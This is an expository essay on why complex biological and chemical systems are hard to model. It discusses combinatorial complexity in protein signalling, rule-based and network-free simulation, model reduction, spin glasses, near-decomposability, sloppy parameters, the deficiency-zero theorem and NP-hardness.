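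Koch proposed grouping the parts into modules, as engineers do with the components of an electronic circuit, and then studying how the modules affect each other. If the thousand proteins of a synapse fell into a hundred modules of ten, testing every group within every module would take 101,300 tests and testing every pair of modules another 4,950, compared with about 10³⁰¹ tests for every possible group of the thousand proteins. *Understanding complexity in neurodegenerative diseases* applies similar reasoning to the whole human body. If each gene in each cell counts as a separate part, there are about 3 × 10³⁶ possible pairs, and the number of all conceivable interactions has more than 10¹⁹ digits. The body's modular organisation makes the real number of interactions much smaller.

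These reductions depend on each module affecting the others only as a unit. Engineers know where a circuit's modules are because people designed them, but biologists have to find the brain's. Jogalekar thinks the brain is probably modular, but he doubts that biologists will have a complete list of its modules soon. He says it is far from clear how to define the modules, which may change from moment to moment.

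## How do a few binding rules produce a network too large to write down?

Cells control many of their proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, which biochemists call *phosphorylation*. Enzymes called kinases attach the groups, and other enzymes called phosphatases remove them. If a protein has *m* sites where this can happen, each with or without a phosphate, it has 2ᵐ possible forms. To apply mass action, a chemist has to treat each form as a separate species with its own equation.

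The steps between forms outnumber the forms. Each step changes one site and leaves the others unchanged. There are *m* ways to choose the site and 2ᵐ⁻¹ arrangements of the rest, which makes *m* × 2ᵐ⁻¹ reversible steps. A protein with ten sites therefore has 1,024 forms and 5,120 steps, although ten short rules, one per site, may cover everything that happens to it. If two copies of the protein can also stick together, each form can pair with itself or with any other form, so there are 1,024 × 1,025 ÷ 2 = 524,800 kinds of pair. Faeder, Blinov and colleagues (2005), in *Combinatorial complexity and dynamical restriction of network flows in signal transduction*, point out that a cell may contain fewer copies of the protein than there are kinds of pair. Biologists call this growth *combinatorial complexity*: the possible species far outnumber the parts and rules that generate them.

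### When ten equations are enough

Nobody needs the 1,024 equations if the sites do not affect each other. Let *p* be the fraction of molecules with a particular site on, *a* the rate at which an empty site gains a phosphate, and *b* the rate at which a filled one loses it. Then

d*p*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*

The other nine sites do not appear in this equation because *a* and *b* do not depend on the condition of those sites. Ten such equations describe the whole protein, and multiplying the results for the ten sites gives the amount of any form, just as multiplying probabilities works for independent coin tosses. This is exact if the sites were independent at the start. Otherwise, the error shrinks toward zero over time.

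The shortcut fails when one site affects another. Imagine two batches of a protein with two sites. In the first batch, half the molecules have both sites on and half have neither. In the second, half have only the first site on and half have only the second. Each site is on in half the molecules of either batch. Now suppose the first site gains a phosphate at a rate of 1 per minute when the second site is off and 10 per minute when the second site is on. In the first batch, every molecule with the first site off also has the second site off, so the reaction starts slowly. In the second batch, every molecule with the first site off has the second site on, so the reaction starts ten times faster. A chemist who knows only the fraction of molecules with each site on cannot predict the starting rate and has to track the sites jointly. If every site's rate depends on all the others, she generally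 has to track every form of the protein.

Some interactions allow a different shortcut. *Adaptor* proteins attach to phosphorylated sites and pass the signal on. If each of ten sites can be bare, phosphorylated or occupied by an adaptor, the protein has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, forms. *Analytical reduction of combinatorial complexity arising from multiple protein modification sites* (2015) shows that far fewer equations are enough if adaptors bind slowly compared with phosphorylation and if one bound adaptor hinders the binding of others. Few combinations of bound adaptors then need tracking, so the model needs only one more equation than there are kinds of adaptor, however many sites the protein has. The paper uses this approach with 11 equations to model nine sites and six adaptors on a receptor for epidermal growth factor (EGF), a protein that stimulates cells to divide.

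### An allergic reaction with 354 species

Faeder and colleagues examined a network that helps start allergic reactions. Mast cells, which release histamine, have surface receptors for the antibody IgE. When something links two of these receptors, a kinase called Lyn attaches phosphates to them. A second kinase, Syk, binds to the phosphorylated receptors, and one Syk molecule can then activate another on the same receptor pair by phosphorylating it. Active Syk sets off the later steps that release histamine.

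The model has four components: Lyn, Syk, the receptor, and a linked pair of antibodies that joins two receptors. Four starting concentrations and 21 rate constants specify it completely. But because Lyn and Syk can occupy the receptors in many combinations, and phosphates can be present or absent at several places, the model contains 354 species connected by 3,680 one-way reactions. In the experiments it represents, the antibodies hardly ever come off once bound, so only 307 species and 2,326 reactions matter.

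These numbers are small enough for a computer to solve every equation, so Faeder and colleagues could see which species the molecules formed. Active Syk could appear in 164 species, but 100 seconds after the antibodies arrived, 12 of them contained more than 95 per cent of it and two contained more than half. One of those two contains two molecules of Lyn and the other contains none. Syk could become active by about 353 million routes of up to ten steps, but 12 routes accounted for half of the activation and about a thousand accounted for 95 per cent. The model has no feedback, and binding at one site does not make binding at another easier, so the concentrations and rate constants alone were enough to confine the activity to a small part of the network.

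Changing the cell's condition shifted activity to other species. With ten times as much Lyn, the share of active Syk in the leading species without Lyn fell more than 1,000-fold. The researchers then made 5,000 random variations of the model, multiplying nearly every constant and concentration by its own factor between a half and two, and another 5,000 with factors between a tenth and ten. In every case, activity was still concentrated in fewer species than if it had been spread evenly. The most abundant species, which held about 30 per cent of the active Syk in the original model, held roughly 10 to 60 per cent under the twofold variations. Under the tenfold variations, its most common share was close to zero.

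### Leaving out the unimportant species

Since 12 species hold nearly all of the active Syk, Faeder and colleagues tested whether most of the others could be deleted. Their program removed species and their reactions while checking six measurable quantities, such as how much of the receptor is phosphorylated. Allowing a typical error of 10 per cent, they reached a model with 49 species and 118 reactions. It matched the full model well under the original conditions, but its error exceeded 10 per cent in the great majority of the twofold variations.

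They also gave detailed results for two other reduced models. They obtained the larger one by allowing an error of only 1 per cent at the conditions used for the reduction.

| Result | 44 species | 83 species |
|---|---|---|
| Error allowed during reduction | 10% | 1% |
| Twofold variations with error below 10% | 4.6% | 16% |
| Twofold variations with error above 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Tenfold variations with error below 10% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

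A very close match under one set of conditions was therefore poor evidence of a match under other conditions, even similar ones. A species with almost no molecules may become abundant when the cell makes more of one protein, so a species that is unimportant in one cell at one time may matter in other cells or at other times. This matters because biologists often want a model to predict the effect of a change, such as removing a phosphorylation site or blocking Lyn.

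The test compared the reduced model with the full model, not with a living cell, although the full model had correctly predicted several experimental results. It also covered only one method of reduction, which deleted species instead of merging them and left the remaining rate constants unchanged. Refitting those constants might have produced a small model that stayed accurate under more conditions. Niemeyer and Sung's reduced petrol mechanism worked across a range of temperatures and pressures because they chose its species to suit that whole range. Faeder and colleagues chose theirs at a single setting, and concluded from the shifting activity that small models valid across a wide range of conditions would be hard to find.

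A simplified model can also fit the available data well enough that its omissions go unnoticed. Blinov, Faeder and colleagues (2006), in *A network model of early events in epidermal growth factor receptor signaling*, revisited an earlier model of the EGF receptor. That model had only 18 species because it assumed, among other things, that all the sites on a pair of receptors gain and lose their phosphates together, and that only one protein at a time can bind to the pair. Without these assumptions, the same interactions gave 356 species and 3,749 reactions, with no additional rate constants. Both models fit the measurements equally well, so only further experiments could show which simplifications were safe. The larger model also predicted that different sites on the receptor would follow different time courses, which the smaller one could not represent.

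### Writing rules instead of reactions

Blinov and colleagues generated those thousands of reactions with BioNetGen, a program that takes a list of binding rules and works out every species and reaction they imply. A rule specifies only the sites that affect an event. In the allergy model, for example, Lyn binds to a phosphorylated site on the receptor with the same rate constant whatever occupies the other sites, so one rule covers 144 reactions. Similarly, organic chemists write "R" for the part of a molecule that a reaction doesn't change.

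Kappa, a computer language based on the same idea, represents each protein as a set of sites that can bind to other sites or change condition. In either system, a modeller who learns that a neighbouring site affects a reaction can replace one rule with two, each with its own constant. Creamer, Stites and colleagues (2012) explain in *Specification, annotation, visualization and simulation of a large rule-based model* that rule-based modelling assumes proteins are modular, so that an interaction depends mostly on the local properties of the parts involved. If every detail of a complex affected every reaction, each rule would describe only one reaction and the method would save no work.

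BioNetGen's full list eventually becomes too long for any computer to store. Creamer and colleagues modelled the EGF receptor and three related receptors, together with the proteins that carry their signals into the cell. In a small selection of the interactions, one EGF receptor has seven relevant components, with 2, 8, 6, 8, 12, 6 and 6 possible conditions, which multiply to 331,776 forms. A pair of these receptors has more than 55 billion. The whole model has 18 proteins and 544 rules, and the number of possible species is far greater than 10¹⁰⁰, too many for a cell to contain one molecule of each or for a computer to store an equation for each.

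A simulation can still follow what happens without a list of every possible species. The program tracks each protein molecule, the state of its sites and its bonds to other molecules. At each step it finds the places where a rule applies, chooses one event at random with a probability that reflects its rate, and updates the molecules involved. A species appears in the simulation only if molecules happen to form it. The time needed to compute each event does not depend on how many species are possible, so total computing time grows in proportion to the number of events. Creamer and colleagues compared this *network-free* method with one that adds species to a list as they appear. The list passed 1,500 species within the first simulated second, and its growth made the second method impractical before it reached one and a half seconds.

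The simulation started from an artificial condition, with every protein separate and unphosphorylated. The researchers picked its constants at random from plausible ranges because most of the real values were unknown, and they presented it as a demonstration of the method, not as a prediction about cells. Network-free simulation removes the need to write down the species, but someone must still measure the constants. Each run produces only one possible history, and every binding event adds to the computing time.

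### Complexes that never settle

Deeds, Krivine and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Complexity and Compositional Drift in Protein Interaction Networks*, used a simulation of this kind to ask which protein complexes would form in a yeast cell if only binding rules controlled their assembly. They included 167 kinds of protein from the cell's main compartment, with 539 known interactions between particular binding sites. Each simulated cell contained about 2.9 million protein molecules, in numbers based on measurements. Lacking better information, they assumed that a protein's sites bind independently, but they prevented the proteins from forming endless chains.

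A program counted nearly 100,000 possible complexes of up to seven proteins. It couldn't count larger ones because checking for duplicates took too much computation. Deeds and colleagues instead counted complexes in simpler artificial networks of the same density, and from these estimated that the full network allows between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ complexes. The proteins in many of these complexes might not physically fit together, but the estimate was still around 10¹² under a fairly strong assumption about crowding.

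Deeds and colleagues ran 15 simulations from identical starting conditions. Each simulated cell soon held about 10,000 different kinds of complex at a time, but two cells shared only 17 per cent of the kinds found in either. The cells had practically the same single proteins, pairs and triplets, but their complexes of nine or more proteins were almost entirely different. Most large complexes existed as a single copy. Each cell's composition also changed over time and, assuming a realistic binding speed, no longer resembled its earlier state after about 0.3 seconds. They called this *compositional drift*.

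Large complexes drifted under every assumption about binding strength that the researchers tried, though the overall amount of drift varied. In some simulations where proteins could form stable rings, two cells shared about 60 per cent of their kinds of complex. The model leaves out how proteins are made and broken down, but breakdown would probably not prevent drift, because yeast proteins last about 42 minutes on average and the simulated mixtures settled in about a second. Leaving out phosphorylation and interactions between binding sites is more serious. Real cells reliably build large machines such as the ribosome, which makes proteins, and the proteasome, which breaks them down, and Deeds and colleagues say these are very unlikely to drift. Their simulation is best read as evidence that such simple binding rules are not enough to assemble these machines.

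Cells could avoid drift by keeping complexes small or by assembling them in a fixed order, so that one protein binds only after another is in place. A fixed order requires sites to affect each other. These interactions make the ten-equation shortcut unusable, but they can also make the outcome more predictable by ruling out most of the possible complexes. When sites are independent, it is easy to calculate how often each one is occupied, but which large complexes exist at any moment is random.

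### Distinctions that make no difference

Three years before the yeast simulations, four of the same researchers had helped find a way to shrink a network without guessing which species matter. Feret, Danos and colleagues, in *Internal coarse-graining of molecular systems* (2009), began by observing that an experimenter can distinguish species that behave identically under the rules. For example, a signalling protein called SOS can attach to the EGF receptor through one intermediate protein or through two. A model can treat these two arrangements as the same if no rule depends on the difference, even though a biochemist can tell them apart.

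Their method replaces complete species with *fragments*, which specify the condition of some sites and leave the rest open. For example, if protein C has one site for protein A and another for protein B, the possible species are A, B, C, AC, CB and ACB. If the sites are independent, the equations split into two sets, one for A and the site it binds on C, and the other for B and the site it binds on C. A computer can find such splits by examining the rules, without running a simulation. Broadly, it keeps sites together if a rule makes a change at one depend on the condition of another, and separates them if no chain of rules requires them to stay together.

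Now suppose C has a third site, and neither A nor B can bind until something occupies it. The equations for A and the equations for B must then both include the third site, but each set can be solved without the other, and both are exact. Even so, multiplying their results no longer gives the amount of C that carries both A and B. If the third site is occupied in half of the molecules, and all of those have bound both A and B, then A is on half of the molecules and B is on half. Multiplying would predict that a quarter carry both, but half do. The fragments correctly predict the total amounts of bound A and bound B, but they do not contain enough information to recover every complete species.

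The method reduced 356 species to 38 variables when applied to 39 rules for early events at the EGF receptor. *Systems Biology of Cancer* describes a larger case, in which 71 rules implied about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ species and the method produced 175,988 fragments. That is still many equations, but a computer can handle them.

Feret and colleagues chose their 38 variables without using the rate constants, so the smaller model remains exact if a rate doubles or rises a hundredfold. It may fail if a rule changes. For example, if biologists discover that the route by which SOS attaches affects a later reaction, the model must distinguish the two arrangements again. Faeder and colleagues, by contrast, chose the 49 species in their allergy model by checking that the model matched well enough at one setting of the constants. Their model may therefore fail if a change in the constants makes a deleted species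 common.

Exact reduction can still leave a large network. If the rules link most of a protein's sites to each other, the fragments become nearly as detailed as the species. In *Reduced modeling of signal transduction*, Koschorreck, Conzelmann and colleagues (2007) noted that models produced by a related exact method could still have very many equations. They proposed dividing networks into layers that researchers could model separately.

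The fragment equations describe concentrations, as mass action does in a flask, and they can leave out information needed to calculate random variation, which matters when a cell has only a few copies of a protein. *Exact maximal reduction of stochastic reaction networks by species lumping* (Cardelli, Perez-Verona and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case by merging species in models that include random variation from the start.

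### Mixtures without a fixed list of parts

The protein models begin with a complete list of proteins and sites, and their rules only rearrange them. In many chemical mixtures, however, reactions produce new kinds of molecule that make further reactions possible. Origin-of-life researchers face this problem when they ask what could have formed from the simple substances on the early Earth.

In *Synthetic connectivity, emergence, and self-regeneration in the network of prebiotic chemistry*, Wołos, Roszak and colleagues (2020) explored such a mixture by computer. They began with a handful of substances, including water, ammonia, methane and hydrogen cyanide, and general rules for reactions that chemists consider plausible under conditions on the early Earth. The program applied the rules to the starting substances, added the products to the list and repeated the process. Within a few rounds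 it generated tens of thousands of molecules, including many that living things use. It also found products that could catalyse later reactions, and cycles that regenerate their own ingredients. Several of the predicted syntheses, including one such cycle, worked when the researchers tried them in the laboratory. These results are good evidence that the rules can identify possible reactions, but they do not establish how much of each molecule a real mixture would contain, which depends on the rates of all the competing reactions.

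Oil refineries also process mixtures of very many compounds, but their engineers mainly need to know the composition of the products. *A Coarse-Graining Algorithm for Complex Chemical Reaction Networks* (Tao and Qiu, 2026) describes a method for shrinking detailed reaction networks for this purpose. The smaller networks still gave the product composition accurately, and they made the main chemical transformations easier to see.

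The *formose reaction* shows how quickly a mixture can grow from one simple ingredient. In alkaline water, formaldehyde, which has a single carbon atom, forms sugars that can lengthen, rearrange, split and combine. A straight-chain sugar of the same type as glucose, with six carbons, has 16 possible spatial arrangements, and each additional carbon doubles the number. No rule of the reaction limits the length of the chain, so the list of possible products has no natural end.

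Baltussen, de Jong and colleagues (2024) used this mixture as a computer in *Chemical reservoir computation in a self-organizing reaction network*. Mathematicians have proved that idealised reaction networks can carry out very general computations, but those networks need careful design, whereas these researchers left the reactions largely to organise themselves. They represented the input by changing the flow of ingredients into a stirred reactor, measured many of the products with a mass spectrometer, and fitted a weighted sum of the measurements to give the desired answer. The system could sort inputs into classes that no weighted sum of the inputs alone could separate, such as the cases where exactly one of two ingredients is plentiful. It could also predict the behaviour of another complex system and forecast a series of values over time. The researchers could do this without predicting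 the mixture's composition from its reactions, because the mixture responded repeatably enough for weights fitted to earlier measurements to give the right answer for later ones.

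## Why is a gas of countless molecules easier to predict than a cell?

A system can have a very large number of possible states and still be predictable. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, which have far more possible states than any of the protein networks biologists model. But anyone who knows the temperature and the number of molecules can calculate the pressure in one line of arithmetic.

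### Weaver's billiard table

In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948) used billiard balls to explain why. Physicists can easily predict the path of one ball with nineteenth-century mechanics, but two or three balls take surprisingly more effort. The same theory applies to ten or fifteen balls, but the calculations take too much work to be practical. With millions of balls on a huge table, some questions become easy again. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but a physicist can calculate how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second and how far a ball travels, on average, between collisions.

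Weaver called this *disorganised complexity*. The system has a very large number of variables, each behaving erratically or in some unknown way, but its average properties are orderly. Predicting those averages doesn't require knowing the local rule. A life insurance company can predict the number of deaths among its customers without knowing when any one of them will die. If each customer has a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year, a company with 100 customers expects one death, though none or two would be unsurprising. With a million customers it expects 10,000, and the actual number will usually be within 200 of that.

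This works only if the individual deviations cancel out. Suppose everyone's risk of dying is 0.5 per cent in a normal year and 5.5 per cent in an epidemic year, which comes one year in ten. The average risk is still 1 per cent, but a company with a million customers faces about 5,000 deaths in a normal year and 55,000 in an epidemic year. Signing up more customers does not make the death rate easier to predict, because the same epidemic affects them all.

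Weaver gave an example in which statistics fail. Someone arranges the balls in a row parallel to one rail and sets them all moving in exactly parallel paths, at right angles to the row. The balls never touch each other or two of the four rails, so a calculation that assumed random motion would get the number of collisions wrong. Only the arrangement has changed, not the number of balls or the laws of motion. On a real table, a ball slightly out of line would eventually hit its neighbour, and the disorder would spread.

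Problems of *organised complexity* involve a sizeable number of factors, interrelated in a particular way that averages don't capture. Weaver's examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does and what determines the price of wheat. He stressed that these problems are different because of their organisation rather than their middling number of variables.

If two nitrogen molecules in a litre of air swap places, nothing measurable changes. But a cell can die if its digestive enzymes escape from their compartments, even though it still contains the same molecules. Some of a cell's parts are also too few to average over. Most human cells, for example, have only two copies of each gene.

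### Magnets and spin glasses

Two kinds of magnetic material show that systems with the same number of states can differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. In the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, each atom has a *spin* that points up or down, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. A block of *N* spins has 2ᴺ states, but we can find the ones with the lowest energy without searching through them. With no outside magnetic field, these are the state with all spins up and the state with all spins down, because every neighbouring pair agrees in both.

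A *spin glass*, such as copper with a little manganese mixed in, also has 2ᴺ states if we describe it in the same way. But the manganese atoms are scattered at random, and depending on the distance between them, some pairs of spins have less energy when they agree and others when they differ.

The smallest example of this problem is a triangle of three spins in which each pair has lower energy when its two spins are opposite. If one spin is up and another is down, the third must match one of them, so no arrangement gives all three pairs their lower energy.

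| Arrangement | Number of states | Unsatisfied pairs if all prefer to agree | Unsatisfied pairs if all prefer to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Two one way, one the other | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Six of the eight states therefore tie for the lowest energy. Physicists call this conflict *frustration*. It arises in any loop with an odd number of pairs that have lower energy when their spins are opposite. If every pair in the loop were in its lower-energy arrangement, the spin direction would reverse an odd number of times around the loop, so the first spin would have to point both ways.

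Mixing pairs of spins that have lower energy when aligned with pairs that have lower energy when opposite does not always cause frustration. If every loop has an even number of the second kind, swapping the labels "up" and "down" on some of the spins makes the system equivalent to an ordinary magnet, in which every pair has lower energy when aligned. In a spin glass, many overlapping loops are frustrated, and a change that lowers the energy of a pair in one loop may raise the energy of a pair in another. Computer scientists have proved that finding the lowest-energy state is, in general, one of a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

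The fraction of spins pointing up is a useful macrovariable for an ordinary magnet. In a spin glass with no external magnetic field, this fraction is close to one half in all the low-energy states, so it does not distinguish between them. Other averages are still predictable. For example, two large samples of the same alloy have almost the same energy per atom, even though their detailed arrangements differ.

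### Chaos in a small system

Even a system with few parts can be unpredictable. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and two angles and two speeds describe its state completely. Small swings are regular, but large ones can be *chaotic*, meaning that a tiny difference in how someone releases the pendulum grows exponentially until the motion is completely different.

Weaver's fifteen balls have this problem too. A modern computer can easily do the calculations that were impractical in his day, but because the balls are round, a small error in where one hits another becomes a larger error in the direction it moves afterwards. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a centimetre after four collisions.

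Chemical reactions can also be chaotic, even with few species. *Mathematical Analysis of Chemical Reaction Systems* (Yu and Craciun, 2018) mentions a mass-action version of the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations that originally described a heated fluid.

Chaos and combinatorial growth are both exponential, but in chaos an error grows with time, whereas in combinatorial growth the number of states grows with the number of parts. Someone predicting a double pendulum has only one starting state to follow but does not know it exactly, so better instruments extend the forecast a little. They do not help someone looking for the lowest-energy state of a spin glass, who may know every interaction between spins exactly and still have too many arrangements to compare.

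Chaos can even make averages easier to predict. Collisions between gas molecules amplify small differences so quickly that special arrangements like Weaver's parallel balls do not last. This makes it practically impossible to predict the path of a single molecule, but it helps to justify treating the gas as disorganised.

### Why modules help

Averaging over similar parts does not solve problems of organised complexity, but the American social scientist Herbert Simon thought that many organised systems have a structure that makes them manageable. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), he described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the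 rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

If the building has twenty rooms of ten cubicles each, an observer needs 200 thermometers at the start, but only twenty after a few hours and one after several days. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Interactions are strong within each subsystem and weak, but not negligible, between subsystems. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends on the others only through aggregate quantities, such as a room's average temperature.

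The method requires the fast and slow changes to have well-separated *time scales*. Suppose temperature differences between cubicles halve every hour, and those between rooms halve every day. After six hours, about 2 per cent of the difference between cubicles remains, compared with 84 per cent of the difference between rooms. If both halved at nearly the same rate, one thermometer per room would never be enough. Chemists use a similar separation when they treat a molecule's nuclei as fixed and calculate how its much faster electrons behave. Niemeyer and Sung also used this kind of separation when they replaced the rate equations of short-lived species in their petrol mechanism with simpler algebraic equations.

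Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such structures might be common. Their watches each have about 1,000 parts. If the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies, but if he is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on.

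Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus then completes only about 44 watches per million attempts, and Simon estimated that each watch takes him about 4,000 times as long as it takes Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, because Simon counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts reach ten. Simon used the example to argue that complex systems form much faster if there are stable intermediate stages, so those found in nature will tend to consist of smaller stable units. He did not take his figure seriously as an estimate for biology.

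Partial results make searching easier in a similar way. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar would have to try half of them on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 trials. The spins in a spin glass can't be solved one at a time, because the best direction for one spin depends on the directions of others.

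It is less clear how well cells and brains fit Simon's description. He acknowledged that there might be complex systems without this structure that we cannot observe or understand, which would make the structure seem more common than it is. The physicist Walter Elsasser thought that the effects of microscopic structure in living organisms spread to every level and cannot simply be averaged out. Simon disagreed, arguing that the details controlling slow development can be separated from those controlling the faster processes of metabolism. That may be right for much of what a cell does, but some details affect the whole body. For example, a one-letter change in both copies of a haemoglobin gene causes sickle-cell anaemia.

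Biologists therefore have to test each system for near-decomposability. Koch's proposal to study the brain by modules depends on the brain being nearly decomposable. Simon noted that nerve cells can interact strongly and specifically over long distances, so the brain's modules need not be groups of neighbouring cells.

### When most constants hardly matter

Near-decomposability reduces the number of variables needed to describe a system's state. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this from a second kind of simplification, in which the system's behaviour depends on only a few combinations of its constants.

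In the reaction A + B ⇌ C, for example, the final amount of C depends on the two rate constants only through their ratio. Researchers call a combination of parameters *stiff* if changing it has a large effect on the behaviour they measure, and *sloppy* if the effect is small. For the final amount of C, the ratio is stiff, and multiplying both constants by the same number is a sloppy change. Measuring how quickly C forms would reveal that change, so what counts as sloppy depends on the measurement.

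In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and the daily biological clock. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred constants. For each model, they calculated how much the concentrations would change if different combinations of constants changed. All 17 models were sloppy, and in all but one, the sloppiest combination could change more than a thousand times as much as the stiffest for the same effect on behaviour.

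They then looked more closely at a model of growth-factor signalling in rat cells, which has 48 constants. Some of the same researchers had earlier fitted it to 68 measurements from 14 experiments. The fit left every constant uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but it gave precise predictions of what the cells would do under new conditions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions could be precise because the measurements had determined the stiff combinations of constants, though not the sloppy ones.

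Measuring the constants one by one would have been much harder. Gutenkunst and colleagues considered predicting the activity of a protein called ERK after the cells received EGF while a drug blocked one branch of the network. Only 24 constants affected this prediction, but matching the precision of the fit would require measuring all 24 to within about 25 per cent. If any one of about 18 of these constants were known only to within a thousandfold range, the prediction could become useless, even if the other 23 were measured that precisely.

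For this model, measuring the whole system gave better predictions than measuring its parts separately. The modellers still needed knowledge of the parts to decide which proteins react with which, and sloppiness does not guarantee that they decided correctly. For example, the 18-species and 356-species models of the EGF receptor fit the same measurements equally well. Modellers also cannot use sloppiness alone to work out which constants to delete, because each stiff combination usually involves many of them. This helps explain why a model with few important combinations can still be hard to shrink.

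Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, traced how such a pattern arises in two models from physics. In one, a particle on a line stays put or jumps up to three places left or right, with seven constants giving the probabilities. All seven matter equally if an observer looks after a single jump, but after many jumps the observations depend mainly on three combinations of them: how fast the number of particles changes, how fast the particles drift, and how fast they spread out.

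Two particles with quite different rules can show why the details disappear. Each turn, the first moves one place left or right with equal probability. The second stays put three times out of four, and otherwise moves two places left or right with equal probability. After one turn, the first is never at its starting point and the second usually is. But the average squared distance moved per turn is 1 for both, so they spread out at the same rate. After 100 turns, each has about a 73 per cent chance of being within ten places of its start. Someone who sees only their positions then needs a great many observations to tell the two rules apart.

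The other model was an Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins with 13 constants. The researchers set it at its critical temperature, where patches of aligned spins occur at every size. When they observed every spin, all 13 constants had measurable effects. As they limited their observations to more widely spaced spins, two combinations of constants mattered about as much as before, one related to temperature and the other to the external magnetic field. The other combinations mattered less and less. Large-scale behaviour can therefore be simple even when fluctuations do not average out over short distances.

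In both cases the simplicity appeared only after coarse-graining, and physicists know which small-scale details they are leaving out. Machta and colleagues point out that many biological models lack such a clear separation between small and large scales. These models may still be sloppy, but researchers often have no systematic way to make them smaller.

### Reaction networks with a guaranteed outcome

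For some chemical networks, a theorem can predict the kind of behaviour without any rate constants. It uses a number called the *deficiency*, which a chemist can work out from the list of reactions. A *complex*, in this theory, is everything on one side of a reaction arrow, such as A + B. Arrows connect the complexes into one or more groups. The formula is

deficiency = number of complexes − number of connected groups − number of independent reactions

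A reaction does not count as independent if adding or subtracting other reactions gives the same net change. The reaction A + B ⇌ C has two complexes in one group. Its reverse step undoes the forward one, so only one of the two steps counts as independent, and the deficiency is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

The *deficiency-zero theorem*, which Martin Feinberg and Fritz Horn developed in the 1970s, applies if the deficiency is zero and every reaction is part of a cycle of arrows leading back to where it began. Under mass action, the network has exactly one steady state in which every species is present, for given totals of whatever the reactions conserve. The concentrations return to this state after a small disturbance. Yu and Craciun describe a quantity resembling energy that keeps falling as the reactions proceed, which rules out endless oscillation. All this is true for any positive rate constants.

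Feinberg (2019) notes in *The Deficiency Zero Theorem* that such networks can have hundreds of species and reactions. The protein with ten phosphorylation sites has 1,024 forms, and if the enzyme concentrations stay constant, each step turns one form into another. The network's deficiency is 1,024 − 1 − 1,023 = 0. Even if every site affects every other, so that ten equations are no longer enough, the mixture will settle into a single steady state. A biologist can know this without measuring any of the 10,240 rate constants, but she needs them to calculate the amount of each form.

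In this example the equations are linear, so older mathematics gives the same answer. The theorem is more useful for networks in which molecules join and split, because their equations can be much harder to analyse. *Product-form stationary distributions for deficiency zero chemical reaction networks* (2008) gives a related result for mixtures with few molecules, where random variation matters. The long-run probability of each combination of molecule counts is a product with one factor for each species, much as for independent coins, though conserved totals can still link the species.

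The theorem guarantees a return only from nearby concentrations. Mathematicians have long conjectured that these networks reach the steady state from any starting point with all species present. Gheorghe Craciun proposed a proof in 2015, but *Weakly reversible deficiency zero realizations of reaction networks* (2025) still calls the statement a conjecture.

Small networks that the theorem doesn't cover can behave less predictably than large ones that it does. Yu and Craciun describe a simplified model of how cells break down sugar, with only two chemical species and a deficiency of one. The model oscillates indefinitely with one set of rate constants but has a single stable steady state when all the constants equal 1.

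Many networks in cells also fall outside the theorem. Suppose one enzyme attaches a phosphate to a protein at a single site and another removes it. Even this simple network has a deficiency of 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 if the model includes the temporary complexes that the enzymes form with the protein. Some cellular networks act as switches, with two or more stable states under the same conditions, and no network that satisfies the theorem can do this.

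A network's size alone does not determine whether it can be a switch. Yu and Craciun describe a family of networks that turn starting substances into products. The version with two substances and one product can never have more than one steady state for given totals, ignoring borderline cases. The version with three substances and two products can have several for some rate constants, but the version with four substances and three products again cannot.

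## Could a faster computer or a cleverer method always do the job?

The deficiency-zero theorem lets a chemist skip a very large calculation. Other theorems limit how often anyone can do this, and they describe different kinds of difficulty. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which no one has found any. A process is *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut to its outcome. A question is *undecidable* if no computer program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

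Of these three limits, irreducibility is often the least serious in practice, because a computer may run a million steps in a second. NP-hardness can make an exact answer impractical to compute for a system of only a few hundred parts. If a question is undecidable, no general method can answer it in every case, however fast the computer is.

### Spin glasses and NP-hardness

The obvious way to find the lowest energy of a spin glass is to compare all its states. A computer that checked a billion billion states per second would need about a second for 60 spins but 40,000 years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more spins in the same time. If the number of steps grew as the cube of the number of spins, the same speedup would allow ten times as many spins.

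In *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* (1982), Francisco Barahona showed that the difficulty of finding the lowest energy depends on the shape of the system. For a flat grid with no magnetic field, he gave a method whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Every frustrated square in such a grid has an odd number of unsatisfied pairs along its sides, so the unsatisfied pairs form chains that run from one frustrated square to another or to the edge of the grid. Finding the lowest energy means finding the set of chains that adds the least energy, and computer scientists have a fast method for that. In three dimensions the chains become surfaces, and the method no longer works.

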